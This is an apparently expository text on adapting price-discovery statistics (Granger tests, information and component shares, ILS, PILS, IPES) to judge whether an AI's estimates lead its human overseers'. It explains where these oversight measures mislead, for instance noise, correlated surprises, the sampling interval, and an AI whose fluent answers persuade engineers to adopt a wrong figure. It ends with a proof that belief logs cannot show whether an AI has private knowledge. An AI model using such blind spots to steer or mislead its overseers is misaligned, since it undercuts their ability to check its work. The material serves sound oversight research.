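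Noise in the answers does similar damage. In the worked example, if the variance of the AI's noise rises from 1 to 4, the share of the engineers' revisions that the AI explains falls from 25 to 10 percent. Elvira reports a simulation with a chain of five series, each driving the next, and 500 observations. Without measurement noise, the Granger test found every true link. At the highest noise level, it found 38 percent of them. Most of the links it reported were still correct, so in that set-up the noise hid leads but created few false ones. A method that models the noise explicitly found every true link, but at the highest noise level only 31 percent of the links it reported were real. Averaging several answers from the AI to reduce the noise takes less effort than either method.

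### Screening many pairs at once

An authority with a thousand bridges, or a company with hundreds of AI systems, may want to run the Granger test on everything. The nearest published attempt is *LLM as a Risk Manager*, which studied 554 markets in the economics section of the prediction exchange Kalshi from October 2021 to November 2025. Each market prices one event, such as a recession in Japan. The researchers converted daily prices to log-odds, tested each series for wandering, and switched to daily changes where they found it. Within each 60-day window, they ran Granger tests on every available pair, in both directions and with one to five lags, and kept the strongest result for each pair. They then took the 100 statistically strongest pairs, asked a small language model, GPT-5-nano, whether the leader could plausibly move the follower through some economic mechanism, and reordered the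 list based on its answers.

To find out whether the model's reordering helped, they compared the top 20 pairs by statistics alone with the top 20 after the reordering. For each set, whenever a leader's price moved over the following 30 days, they took a matching position in the follower and held it for a week. They did this in 18 successive test periods.

| | Statistics alone | With the language model |
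|---|---|---|
| Winning trades | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Average win | $724 | $636 |
| Average loss | $649 | $347 |
| Total profit | $4,100 | $12,500 |

The pairs that survived Granger screening alone did barely better than a coin toss, a warning that a small p-value can mean little after a large search. The 554 markets could form up to about 153,000 pairs, although not all the markets traded at the same time, and picking the best of ten tests for each pair makes false positives more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 40 percent of the time, but these ten overlap, so the true figure is lower. An overseer can avoid most of this problem by fixing the pair, the direction and the rule for choosing lags before looking at the log.

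The language model mainly helped by removing pairs that lost a lot of money. It might have identified them from outcomes in its training data, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only trades made after May 2024, the model's training cutoff. The filter's advantage in the share of winning trades almost vanished (62.1 percent with it, 61.8 without), but it still cut the average loss from $700 to $418 and raised total profit from $3,800 to $7,200. The filter therefore seems to have some effect, though profit only indirectly measures whether one event really moves another.

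A plausibility filter would not help much with a single AI and its overseers. It discards pairs for which nobody can think of a mechanism, but it is easy to see how an AI's estimate might influence the engineers who read it. The filter would therefore keep the pair even if the AI led only because it reacted faster to public news.

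## Computing information share and component share

The tests so far compare revisions without using the distance between the two estimates. Suppose the AI's estimate for the bridge is 22 years and the engineers' is 30. If the two usually end up close together, we can expect from the eight-year gap that at least one of them will be revised. Economists calculate the information share (IS) and the component share (CS) from how such gaps close.

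Two series are cointegrated when each wanders without limit but the gap between them does not. *Stalking the "Efficient Price" in Market Microstructure Specifications* (Hasbrouck, 2000) illustrates how this differs from correlation. The daily high-water marks of the Hudson River at two Manhattan streets are highly correlated but not cointegrated, because neither wanders without limit. The share prices of Ford and General Motors do wander, and they tend to rise and fall together, but one firm could go bankrupt while the other thrives, so the gap between their prices could grow without limit. The buying and selling quotes for General Motors shares are almost certainly cointegrated, since the difference between them can't go negative or grow forever.

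### Why revisions alone mislead

In *One Security, Many Markets*, the paper that introduced the information share, Hasbrouck (1995) used a small model that carries over easily to the bridge. The AI's estimate $A_t$ is a random walk, meaning that each day's change is unpredictable. The engineers' estimate $O_t$ is the AI's estimate from two days earlier plus fresh noise:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad O_t = A_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

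Both $w_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ have variance 1, and the delay is exactly two days. But if an analyst regresses the engineers' revision on the last four revisions from each side, the coefficients on the AI's revisions are 1 at two days, 0.72 at three days and 0.44 at four. The engineers therefore appear to take most of a week to absorb each change. Adding more lags doesn't fix this, because the correct equation in revisions has infinitely many lags.

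The trouble comes from the engineers' noise. If it pushes their estimate a year too high on Monday, the estimate will tend to drop back on Tuesday. To predict the drop, the analyst needs to know that the estimate is too high, and a single revision doesn't contain that. The regression can only piece it together from a long run of past revisions. Adding the gap solves the problem at once:

$$\Delta O_t = (A_{t-1} - O_{t-1}) - \Delta A_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

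Here $\Delta$ means the change since the day before. The equation is exact, with one gap and one lag.

### The error-correction model

Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-integration and Error Correction*, developed the general connection between cointegration and equations like this one. For an AI and its overseers, the error-correction model has two equations:

$$\Delta A_t = \alpha_A\,(A_{t-1} - O_{t-1} - \mu) + \text{lagged revisions} + e^A_t$$

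$$\Delta O_t = \alpha_O\,(A_{t-1} - O_{t-1} - \mu) + \text{lagged revisions} + e^O_t$$

The constant $\mu$ allows for a persistent difference between the two estimates, for instance if the engineers are always two years more cautious than the AI. The coefficients $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_O$ measure how quickly each party closes the gap. When the AI's estimate is higher, the AI closes the gap by lowering its estimate and the engineers by raising theirs, so $\alpha_A$ is normally negative and $\alpha_O$ positive. The residuals $e^A_t$ and $e^O_t$ are the parts of each revision that the model could not predict. To fit the model, the analyst subtracts the average gap and then runs two ordinary regressions.

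Suppose the AI closes 0.1 of the gap per day and the engineers close 0.4, with no standing difference and no lagged revisions. Both estimates start at 30 years. The AI's estimate then drops to 20, and there are no further surprises. The next day, the engineers' estimate falls by four years to 26 and the AI's rises by one to 21, which leaves a gap of five years. A day later the estimates are 24 and 21.5. The gap halves every day, and both estimates settle at 22.

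Hasbrouck warns that a good fit does not show that the engineers look at the gap and respond to it, because several error-correction models with different gaps can fit the same data equally well. Two series can also be cointegrated because one is a forecast of the other. An AI trained to predict next month's committee estimate would stay close to the committee's estimates and lead them, even if it had learned only how the committee behaves.

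### The permanent component and component share

In the example, the AI's estimate fell by ten years, and eight years of that drop lasted. If the engineers' estimate had fallen by ten years instead, while the AI's stayed at 30, both estimates would have ended at 28, so only two years of the drop would have lasted. The component shares are the fractions that last, 0.8 for the AI and 0.2 for the engineers.

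The general derivation looks for a weighted average of the two estimates that the gap does not move. The weights have to satisfy

$$w_A\,\alpha_A + w_O\,\alpha_O = 0, \qquad w_A + w_O = 1$$

which gives

$$\mathrm{CS}_A = w_A = \frac{\alpha_O}{\alpha_O - \alpha_A} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.1} = 0.8$$

With these weights the average is $M_t = 0.8A_t + 0.2O_t$. The AI's response to the gap contributes $-0.08$ to its daily change and the engineers' response contributes $+0.08$. These cancel, leaving $0.8\,e^A_t + 0.2\,e^O_t$. The average $M_t$ is the permanent component because it moves only when there is a surprise and has no tendency to move back.

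Gonzalo and Granger (1995), in *Estimation of common long-memory components in cointegrated systems*, proposed building the permanent component as a weighted average of the observed series. When the equations include lagged revisions, this average is generally not a pure random walk, so it differs from the permanent component in Hasbrouck's measure. But Yan and Zivot (2007), in *A Structural Analysis of Price Discovery Measures*, show that the long-run effects of the two surprises are still in the ratio $w_A$ to $w_O$, so the same weights can be used to calculate both shares.

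The formula gives the larger share to whoever adjusts less. If the engineers ignored the AI completely and the AI slowly adjusted toward them, $\alpha_O$ would be zero and the engineers' CS would be 1. That share could reflect better knowledge of bridges, or it could reflect only stubbornness.

### Information share and the order of the series

CS does not depend on how large anybody's surprises are. As de Jong (2002), in *Measures of Contributions to Price Discovery*, points out, this is the main difference between it and IS, which does take their variability into account. IS starts from the variance of the permanent movements:

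$$V = w_A^2\sigma_A^2 + w_O^2\sigma_O^2 + 2\rho\, w_A w_O\, \sigma_A \sigma_O$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_O$ are the standard deviations of the surprises, and $\rho$ is the correlation between surprises on the same day. If $\rho$ is zero, the last term disappears, leaving one term for each party. If both variances are also 1, the AI's IS is $0.64/0.68$, or 94 percent. This is higher than its CS because squaring shrinks the engineers' weight from 0.2 to 0.04. If the engineers' surprises had a standard deviation of 4 instead, the AI's IS would be 50 percent, and its CS would still be 0.8.

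Surprises usually are correlated, though, because both parties sometimes react to the same thing on the same day. The last term in $V$ then belongs to both of them, and the data don't show how to divide it. Hasbrouck deals with this by putting one series first and crediting it with everything the two surprises share, then repeating the calculation with the other series first. The tool for this is the Cholesky factorisation, which for two series amounts to a small regression. With the AI first and both variances equal to 1, it splits the engineers' surprise into a part that the AI's surprise predicts and an unrelated remainder $z_t$, also with variance 1:

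$$e^O_t = \rho\, e^A_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z_t$$

Substituting this into the permanent movement gives

$$\Delta M_t = (0.8 + 0.2\rho)\, e^A_t + 0.2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z_t$$

so the AI's IS is $(0.8 + 0.2\rho)^2 / V$. If the engineers go first, the AI gets credit only for the part of its surprise that theirs does not predict, and its IS is $0.64\,(1-\rho^2)/V$.

With $\rho = 0.5$, $V$ is 0.84. The AI's information share is $0.81/0.84$ if it goes first and $0.48/0.84$ if it goes last. With $\rho = 0.9$, $V$ is 0.968 and the two values are $0.9604/0.968$ and $0.1216/0.968$.

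| Correlation of surprises | AI's CS | AI's IS, engineers first | AI's IS, AI first | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 57% | 96% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 13% | 99% | 56% |

Researchers often report the midpoint of the two bounds, as Plazuelo Pascual, Tardón Rubio and colleagues (2025) note in *Price Discovery in Cryptocurrency Markets*. This is risky because, as the correlation approaches 1, the bounds approach 0 and 100 percent and the midpoint approaches 50, whatever the adjustment speeds are. So a midpoint of 56 percent can mean that the two parties contribute about equally, or that their contributions can't be separated using the log.

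More data of the same kind won't narrow the bounds, because they are not a confidence interval. In his overview, Hasbrouck simulated two identical markets for 100,000 periods and found bounds of 21 and 79 percent, although CS came out at exactly one half, the correct answer. Recording more often does help, because a move and the response to it then fall into different steps. The correlation between General Motors price changes on two exchanges falls from close to 1 over a month to close to 0 over a second. *Price Discovery and Common Factor Models* (Tse, Baillie and colleagues, 2002) found that IS and CS usually agree when there is no correlation and typically disagree when there is a lot.

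### Reading the numbers

The AI's CS of 0.8 means that four fifths of an unexpected change in its estimate lasts, while the rest disappears as the estimate moves back towards the engineers'. It doesn't mean that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, or that it moved first 80 percent of the time.

If the bounds on the AI's IS are 57 and 96 percent, its surprises account for more than half of the variance of the lasting movements, however the analyst divides the shared part, and this is evidence that the AI leads. If the bounds are 13 and 99 percent, the same adjustment speeds don't show who leads, because either party could account for most of the variance.

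Hasbrouck meant IS to measure "who moves first" and was explicit about what it leaves out. It does not measure how much information the prices contain in total, or which market has the best prices. A market could have an IS of 100 percent while quoting the worst prices and adjusting the most slowly. (Even as a measure of who moves first, both shares go wrong when one series is much noisier than the other, which is why Putniņš examined the information leadership share.)

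IS was first applied to the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones index, at one-second intervals from August to October 1993. The New York Stock Exchange had a median IS of at least 92.7 percent, although it handled only about 54 percent of the trades in the median stock. Many regional exchanges copied its quotes. Near the end of one trading day, a New York dealer quoted Allied Signal, a stock worth about $74, at more than $100, presumably by mistake. Two regional exchanges followed within four seconds, and followed again when New York corrected the quote half a minute later.

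New York reversed its error, so the error left no permanent movement for IS to count. But if an AI made a similar mistake about a bridge, the engineers copied it and neither party ever corrected it, the calculation would count the mistake as new information. A movement is "permanent" if both series stay at their new levels, and the formulas include no data on the bridge itself.

### What the belief series have to be like

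The AI and its overseers must estimate the same thing. If the AI estimates when the bridge will become unsafe and the engineers estimate when the authority will replace it, their estimates can keep diverging without either being wrong. Logging the expected end date instead of the years remaining also helps, because the years remaining fall by one every year even when there is no news.

The estimates also have to converge eventually. If the engineers look at the AI's estimate, reject it and stay at 30 for good, the gap never closes and there is no shared permanent component to divide up. The software will still print two shares, so an analyst should first test that each series wanders and that the gap between them doesn't. The worked example in the previous section would have failed this test, because each party's noise stayed in its estimate for good and the two estimates would have drifted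 apart. Even market prices do not always converge. *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* covers more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the campaign and finds that prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges.

The method also needs many revisions, which is probably the hardest condition for overseers to meet. With the speeds in the worked example, uncorrelated surprises and 200 daily records, sampling error alone would spread the estimated CS from roughly 0.66 to 0.94. With 50 records, the range would be about 0.5 to 1.1. Both ranges assume fresh thinking every day. If the engineers revise twice a year, a daily log consists mostly of copies of old answers, and the smooth daily adjustment in the equations describes their behavior poorly. The analyst cannot avoid the copies by leaving the gaps empty,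 as the Hayashi-Yoshida estimator does, because IS and CS need a value for both series at every step.

### Probabilities end at 0 or 1

A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so its variance can't keep growing as a random walk's does. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability $p$ and revises until the answer is known, the expected squares of her revisions, including the last jump to 0 or 1, add up to exactly $p(1-p)$. Starting from 50 percent, the total is 0.25, whether the question stays open for a week or a decade. Revisions of constant size would eventually exceed this total, so revisions have to become smaller or rarer at some point.

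Resolution causes a separate problem. When the bridge closes, both parties' probability of closure goes to 1, and the gap disappears because everyone can see the barriers. The model would count this as adjustment, and a single large jump at the end could outweigh all the earlier changes.

Log-odds remove the limits at 0 and 1, but they don't produce a true random walk. Suppose a forecaster is at 80 percent and is waiting for a test that will move her to 90 percent with probability 2/3 or to 60 percent with probability 1/3. Her average probability after the test is still 80 percent, but her average log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.60. Well-calibrated log-odds tend to drift away from zero in this way, and they become infinite when the question resolves.

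It may be better to choose questions with no fixed deadline. One example is the chance that the bridge will close within the next five years, asked again every day. Because the five-year window moves forward each day, forecasts have no final answer to jump to while the bridge is open. If the question must have a deadline, the analyst can stop the log well before the answer becomes obvious, and can calculate the shares with both raw probabilities and log-odds to see whether they change.

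### Nine betting platforms and one election

Aktuğ and Torul (2026) describe *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* as the first application of these shares to prediction markets. They collected the implied probability of a Trump victory on nine platforms every five minutes from January to November 2024. The platforms were Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain; Betfair and Kalshi, exchanges where people bet against each other; and six sportsbooks, which set their own odds. Ordinary Granger tests were little use for ranking the platforms, because 36 of the 42 possible leads among seven of them were statistically significant.

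They converted the probabilities to log-odds and confirmed that each series had no fixed average to return to. Seven platforms tracking one underlying probability should have six independent long-run relationships between them, but the tests clearly supported only five, so they imposed the sixth on theoretical grounds. Their main results leave out three platforms, two because they joined during the year and one because of stale prices.

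| Platform | IS, lower to upper bound | IS midpoint | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 38–58% | 48% | 0.37 |
| Betfair | 27–47% | 37% | 0.41 |
| BetOnline | 3–19% | 11% | 0.18 |
| Bovada | 1–11% | 6% | 0.11 |
| Unibet | 0–8% | 4% | 0.08 |
| William Hill | 0–5% | 2% | −0.15 |

Aktuğ and Torul credit Polymarket and Betfair with nearly 85 percent of the information shares. But the midpoints in the table add up to about 108 percent, so the pair's portion of the total is closer to 78 percent. Which of the two ranks first depends on the measure. William Hill's CS can be negative because the regressions don't force a series to move towards the others. Aktuğ and Torul interpret the negative value as systematic overshooting.

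Switching from log-odds to raw probabilities barely mattered. In a version with seven platforms, Polymarket's IS went from 43 to 42 percent. This is only mildly reassuring for other uses, because the probabilities stayed between about 27 and 80 percent, where the two scales are nearly proportional. That approximation fails near zero, which is where an AI estimating the chance of a rare disaster would be working.

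The stale prices came from Everygame, a sportsbook whose odds changed in only 0.1 percent of the five-minute intervals, but it received an IS of 21 percent in the seven-platform version. When a platform carries an old price forward and then catches up in one jump, the square of that jump can be far larger than the sum of the squares of the small moves it replaced. Ten moves of one point contribute 10 to the variance, while one move of ten points contributes 100. Around the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, Everygame's IS was 51 percent, although it had updated its odds only twice. Answers from a committee of engineers that meets once a month would show much the same pattern. Carrying answers forward made the slower party look like a follower in the earlier cross-correlations, but here it can make the slower party look like the leader.

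In the last month of the campaign, Pinnacle, another sportsbook, had a CS of 0.22, slightly higher than Betfair's, but an IS of only 3 percent. Its CS was high because it adjusted little towards the other platforms, and its IS was low because its own surprises added little to the lasting movements.

All of these shares are imprecise, even though the seven-platform model used 16,460 observations. The ordering bounds for Polymarket in that model were 29 and 57 percent, but the 90 percent confidence interval, which Aktuğ and Torul computed by repeatedly resampling the data, ran from 2 to 84 percent. The shares also depended on the time step. Polymarket's IS fell from 43 percent with five-minute data to 12 percent with hourly data, while Betfair's rose from 28 to 43 percent. When Aktuğ and Torul removed William Hill, which seemed to contribute almost nothing, Polymarket's IS dropped to 8 percent.

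## How noise, overreaction and sampling change the shares

Some of the instability in the election shares is ordinary sampling error, which a longer log would reduce. But IS and CS also depend on how noisy each series is, how far each side moves its estimate at first and how often the analyst records the estimates. A longer log wouldn't remove these effects, and an AI probably differs from its overseers in both noise and the size of its first moves.

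### Lasting news and passing noise

The surprises in the error-correction model, $e^A_t$ and $e^O_t$, are only forecasting errors, and a forecasting error can have more than one cause. Yan and Zivot trace each surprise to two underlying shocks:

$$e^A_t = d^P_A\,\eta^P_t + d^T_A\,\eta^T_t, \qquad e^O_t = d^P_O\,\eta^P_t + d^T_O\,\eta^T_t$$

The permanent shock $\eta^P_t$ is news, and one unit of it eventually moves both estimates by one year. The transitory shock $\eta^T_t$ temporarily pushes the estimates apart, as when an engineer misreads a gauge. The coefficients measure how far each estimate moves in the period when a shock arrives.

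Under this model the component share turns out to be

$$\mathrm{CS}_A = \frac{d^T_O}{d^T_O - d^T_A}$$

which contains no response to news at all. (The adjustment speeds, from which analysts normally calculate CS, are proportional to the responses to transitory shocks, so the two formulas agree.) In the bridge example, the AI's CS of 0.8 means that a passing disturbance moves the engineers' estimate four times as far as the AI's, in the opposite direction. If both parties took in all news at once and only the engineers had any noise, the AI's CS would be 1, however small that noise was. And if noise moved both parties equally far in opposite directions, each would have a CS of 0.5, even if the engineers took in all the news on the first day and the AI took in a hundredth of it.

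IS does contain the responses to news, but mixes them with the responses to noise. When the surprises are uncorrelated,

$$\mathrm{IS}_A = \frac{d^P_A\, d^T_O}{d^P_A\, d^T_O - d^T_A\, d^P_O}$$

so the AI can have a high IS because it responds strongly to news or because the engineers respond strongly to noise. Yan and Zivot give an example in which one market closes 80 percent of its distance from the true value each period and the other closes 20 percent. With equal noise, the faster market has a CS of 0.5 and an IS of 0.8. If noise moves the faster market nine times as far as the slower one, its CS falls to 0.1 and its IS to 0.31, and both measures name the slower market as leader.

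### A slow, steady series can win

Putniņš used simulations to map where this happens. The true value moved randomly by about one basis point (a hundredth of a percent) per second, and a reference series followed it 5 seconds late with noise of 5 basis points. The delay of a second series varied from 0 to 10 seconds and its noise from 0 to 10 basis points, giving an 11 by 11 grid. Each cell had 1,000 samples of 21,600 observations, roughly the number of seconds in a trading day.

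In one cell, the second series had a delay of 7 seconds, 2 seconds longer than the reference, but only 1 basis point of noise. Its IS was 0.70 and its CS was 0.85. With the same delay and 5 basis points of noise, its IS was 0.27 and its CS was 0.37. Over the whole grid, CS gave the wrong leader in 43 cells and IS did so in 24.

If an analyst averages an AI's answers over twenty runs, the AI's series will probably be steadier than the engineers', whose number may depend on who is on duty and how cautious she feels. The AI could then score higher on both shares even if the engineers learned about a crack on Monday and the AI learned about it on Wednesday. Averaging the AI's answers helps the Granger test, but it also widens the difference in noise between the two series unless the analyst averages over several engineers too.

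Fluency can raise the AI's share in another way. If well-written explanations persuade the engineers to close 0.8 of the gap per day instead of 0.4, the AI's CS rises from 0.80 to 0.89, although the AI knows nothing new.

Noise can also distort the estimates themselves. Fernandes and Scherrer (2022) show that when noise has richer dynamics of its own, the standard estimates of these shares are typically inconsistent, meaning they don't converge on the right value however long the log is. Their correction uses instrumental variables, which are extra quantities related to the true series but not to its noise. In their data, which series came out as the leader depended heavily on whether they made the correction. An AI that keeps notes between sessions might well have this kind of noise, since a misreading on Monday could stay in the notes until Friday.

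### Cancelling the noise

Because CS contains only the responses to noise and IS contains both kinds, dividing one by the other should leave the responses to news. That is the idea behind the information leadership share (ILS), which Putniņš built from an expression of Yan and Zivot's:

$$\mathrm{IL}_A = \left|\frac{\mathrm{IS}_A}{\mathrm{IS}_O}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{CS}_O}{\mathrm{CS}_A}\right|, \qquad \mathrm{ILS}_A = \frac{\mathrm{IL}_A}{\mathrm{IL}_A + \mathrm{IL}_O}$$

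If the assumptions hold, $\mathrm{IL}_A$ equals $|d^P_A / d^P_O|$, and an ILS above 0.5 means that the AI responds more strongly to news at first. In the bridge example with uncorrelated surprises, the AI's IS is 16 times the engineers' and its CS is 4 times theirs, so its IL is 4 and its ILS is 0.94.

The derivation assumes that there are only two series, driven by one permanent shock and one transitory shock, and that the surprises are uncorrelated. An AI and its overseers would break the assumption of a single transitory shock, because a language model's random variation and an engineer's misreading are separate sources of noise. Putniņš's simulation also broke it by giving each series its own noise, yet ILS made no errors anywhere on the grid. ILS did slightly less well in a second simulated model, where each series took in part of the news at once and the rest one period later. Noise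 had some effect on ILS in that model, though much less than on IS and CS.

The choice of measure can reverse a published conclusion. Rittler concluded that futures dominated price discovery in the European carbon permit market and that their dominance was growing. Putniņš calculated ILS for that study and found that the spot price led and the futures' contribution was shrinking.

Some of the best evidence that ILS detects information comes from criminal cases. In *Price discovery in stock and options markets*, Patel, Putniņš and colleagues (2019) compared share prices with the prices implied by options, which are much noisier because options trade less and have a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Earlier work had put the options' IS as low as 6 percent. Because noise in short samples pulls even ILS away from 0 and 1, Patel and colleagues scored each stock on each day by whether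 its options had an ILS above one half. By this measure, options led about 29 percent of the time. They also collected every insider-trading case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission prosecuted over 16 years. When the insiders traded options, the options' ILS was significantly higher, but their IS and CS were not. Human overseers' estimates may be similarly noisy, so that IS and CS miss many of the occasions when the overseers knew first.

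Shrestha and Lee pointed out that ILS equals 0.5 whenever IS and CS agree, even if both are 0.99, which looks absurd. Shen and Zivot (2024) reply in *In Defense of Information Leadership Share* that 0.5 is the right answer, because when surprises are uncorrelated, IS and CS agree only if both series initially respond equally to news. The shares are 0.99 in that example because noise moves the other series 99 times as far. The algebra is correct, but Shen and Zivot accept that ILS may fail when surprises are correlated.

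### Surprises on the same day

An AI's surprises will often be correlated with its engineers', because both read the same inspection reports. If the correlation in the bridge example rises from 0 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the AI's ILS falls from 0.94 to 0.41, which makes the engineers the leader. At a correlation of 0.9, the AI's ILS is 0.09.

This happens because analysts usually put the midpoint of the IS bounds into the formula. Correlation pulls that midpoint towards one half but leaves CS at 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the AI's IS is only 3.3 times the engineers', and dividing by the CS ratio of 4 gives less than 1. As the correlation approaches 1, so does the IS ratio, until ILS depends only on CS and falls as CS rises. A steady AI tends to have a high CS, so the error lowers its ILS, and overseers who relied on ILS could conclude that they were ahead of the AI when it was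 ahead of them.

Shen, Zhang and Zivot (2024), in *Leverage Corrections to Price Discovery Measures*, describe a repair. It replaces IS with a price discovery share (PDS), which gives each party half of the variance they have in common. In the notation of the bridge example,

$$\mathrm{PDS}_A = \frac{w_A^2\sigma_A^2 + \rho\, w_A w_O\,\sigma_A\sigma_O}{V} = w_A\, d^P_A$$

Dividing by CS now cancels the weight $w_A$ and leaves the first response to news, whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 the first responses are $0.9/0.84 = 1.07$ for the AI and $0.6/0.84 = 0.71$ for the engineers. The repaired measure, called the price information leadership share (PILS), compares their squares:

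$$\mathrm{PILS}_A = \frac{1.07^2}{1.07^2 + 0.71^2} = 0.69$$

The AI leads again. In *A new leadership share measure for price discovery*, Lien, Roseman and Shi derived their measure differently from PILS, but it gives the same numbers. This match supports the algebra but isn't independent evidence about who leads.

The leverage in the title refers to another bias. Some funds are built to return two or three times the daily return of a share index, and ordinary measures tend to rank them as leaders because they move further. The correction divides each party's first response by its long-run response. After this correction, a plain fund tracking the S&P 500 led the leveraged ones more than 90 percent of the time. Belief series can have the same problem if engineers habitually hedge. If their log-odds always move half as far as the AI's, the AI's first moves will look large even on days when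 both react equally fast, unless the analyst rescales one of the series.

### Overreaction

ILS and PILS both assign a larger share to the price with the larger first response. In *Misguided Price Discovery*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this confuses a strong reaction with a correct one. Their main case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the prices of SPY and IVV, two funds that track the same index of American stocks, briefly diverged. IVV fell much further before rebounding. Its estimated first response dropped below −2, meaning it initially moved in the wrong direction and more than twice as far as the lasting news warranted. PILS squares the responses, which removed the minus sign, and SPY's share fell to about 5 percent.

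They propose that the leader should be the party whose first response is closest to 1, the long-run effect. Each party's error is $E_i = |d^P_i - 1|$, and the new share, the instantaneous pricing efficiency share (IPES), is

$$\mathrm{IPES}_A = \frac{e^{-E_A}}{e^{-E_A} + e^{-E_O}}$$

This gave SPY about 95 percent during the crash. In the bridge example, the AI overshoots by 0.07 and the engineers undershoot by 0.29, so the AI leads with a share of 0.55. This lead is larger than it looks, because even a party that responds perfectly gets only 0.73 against one that doesn't respond at all. The errors are therefore worth reporting too, especially since two parties that both overshoot badly would each get about half.

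The choice between PILS and IPES can greatly change a steady AI's share. In one simulation by Shen and colleagues, one series immediately covered 90 percent of the distance to the new value, while the other covered 150 percent. PILS gave the steadier series a 26 percent share and IPES gave it 60 percent. If the steadier series is an AI and the other is a committee that overreacts to bad news, PILS would give the AI too little credit for its better judgement. It would also give too much credit to an AI that overreacts to news.

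A weakness of IPES is that, when the model has no lagged revisions, it always gives the same leader as CS, the measure that did worst in Putniņš's grid. This happens because the two first responses, weighted by the component shares, always average exactly 1. In the bridge example, $0.8 \times 1.07 + 0.2 \times 0.71 = 1$. If one party overshoots, the other must undershoot, and the party with the larger CS always has the smaller error. With lagged revisions, the two measures can disagree.

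Like the other shares, IPES does not depend on the bridge's actual condition. If a fluent AI persuades the engineers to adopt its number in full, its first response is exactly 1 and its error is zero, even if the bridge is sound and the number is wrong.

Shen and Zivot raise a different objection, that IS, CS and ILS all measure only the first period. They would judge leadership by adding up the errors over the whole adjustment. This makes no difference in the bridge example, because both parties' errors halve every day. It would matter when comparing a committee that does nothing for a day and then gets the answer right with an AI that moves halfway at once and takes a month to move the rest of the way.

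*A Structural Approach To Information Shares*, by Korenok, Mizrach and Radchenko, describes problems with each of four measures, including IS, CS and one of Yan and Zivot's. Its simulations show that inferences about how uncertain the shares are can be fragile. An analyst comparing an AI with a team of engineers would do better to publish the two first responses, with their uncertainty, than to rely on one share.

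### How often to record

Suppose that the AI and the engineers go on thinking exactly as in the bridge example, with uncorrelated daily surprises, but the authority records both estimates only once every 7 or 30 days. The measures for the AI become:

| Interval | Correlation of surprises | CS | IS bounds | IS midpoint | ILS | PILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
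| 7 days | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.33–0.98 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 30 days | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.08–1.00 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

Over a week, the engineers can catch up with most of what moved the AI, so both weekly surprises contain the same news and the correlation rises. The IS midpoint moves towards one half and the engineers become the leader by ILS, although the underlying beliefs are the same.

Dias, Fernandes and Scherrer, in *Price discovery in a continuous-time setting*, prove the general result for a model of this kind. CS is the same at every sampling interval, but as the interval lengthens, the midpoint of IS moves toward one half for two series, or $1/k$ for $k$ series. IS values from different intervals are therefore not comparable, and an authority that logs one AI daily and another weekly can't use IS to tell which has the larger lead over its engineers. The drift may partly explain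 why Polymarket's IS among seven platforms fell from 43 to 12 percent with hourly data, since one seventh is about 14 percent, but it can't explain why Betfair's rose to 43 percent.

Dias and colleagues also show how to estimate the IS that continuous recording would give. They tested this on 30 American stocks with intervals of one to five minutes. CS was stable for almost all the stocks, and the corrected IS was stable for nearly all the heavily traded ones. For eight of the ten thinly traded stocks, the corrected IS still changed with the interval, because the estimated correlation between the markets rose from 0.61 to 0.86 as the interval grew. Engineers who revise twice a month are much more like a thinly traded stock, so the correction probably won't make the IS stable for a sparse log. CS is therefore the share to compare across intervals, although noise affects it most.

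Very short intervals cause the opposite problem. Because IS counts only the response in the first period, Yan and Zivot warn that at high frequencies it may pick up temporary frictions and miss most of the adjustment. In an hourly log, the AI will have read a new inspection report before the engineers have opened it. The engineers' first response will be zero, even if they reach a better estimate by the afternoon. A sensible interval is the time the authority would need to act on a new estimate, perhaps a day for a weight limit, and the analyst should set it before looking at any results.

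## Why two belief series cannot tell private knowledge from speed

When an AI's beliefs change before its overseers' do, private access and faster reactions can produce exactly the same pair of belief series. Steadier answers and a better recording interval would therefore not show which explanation is right, though they would remove many of the distortions in the shares.

### The proof

Suppose each day $t$ brings one new fact about the bridge, which changes its remaining life by $u_t$ years. In the speed world, each fact enters the public archive on the day it arises. The AI reads it that day, and the engineers read it five days later. In the private world, an inspection robot sends each fact only to the AI on the day it arises. A contractor files it in the archive five days later, and the engineers read it that day.

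In both worlds, the estimates follow the same equations:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad O_t = A_{t-5} + f_t$$

The engineers' estimate matches the AI's from five days earlier because the engineers have by then added up the same facts. The term $f_t$ is a temporary error in the engineers' estimate, such as one from a misread gauge.

The two worlds differ only in the publication date, which is $t$ in the speed world and $t+5$ in the private world. Neither equation contains this date. Both worlds therefore use the same equations to turn facts and errors into estimates, and since the facts and errors also have the same probabilities, the two belief series have the same joint distribution in each world.

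A statistic is a rule that turns the log into a number, so every statistic also has the same distribution in both worlds. If the facts and errors have variance 1, the correlation between the two sets of revisions peaks at 0.58 at a lag of five days, and the AI's CS and IS are both 100 percent, whichever world the log came from. The same goes for F statistics, estimates of ILS and anything a neural network could compute from the two series. A test that wrongly reports private access in 5 percent of speed worlds will report it in only 5 percent of private worlds. In Bayesian terms,

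$$\frac{\Pr(\text{log} \mid \text{private access})}{\Pr(\text{log} \mid \text{speed})} = 1$$

so an analyst who starts out 70 percent confident that the AI is merely fast should still be 70 percent confident after a century of daily records.

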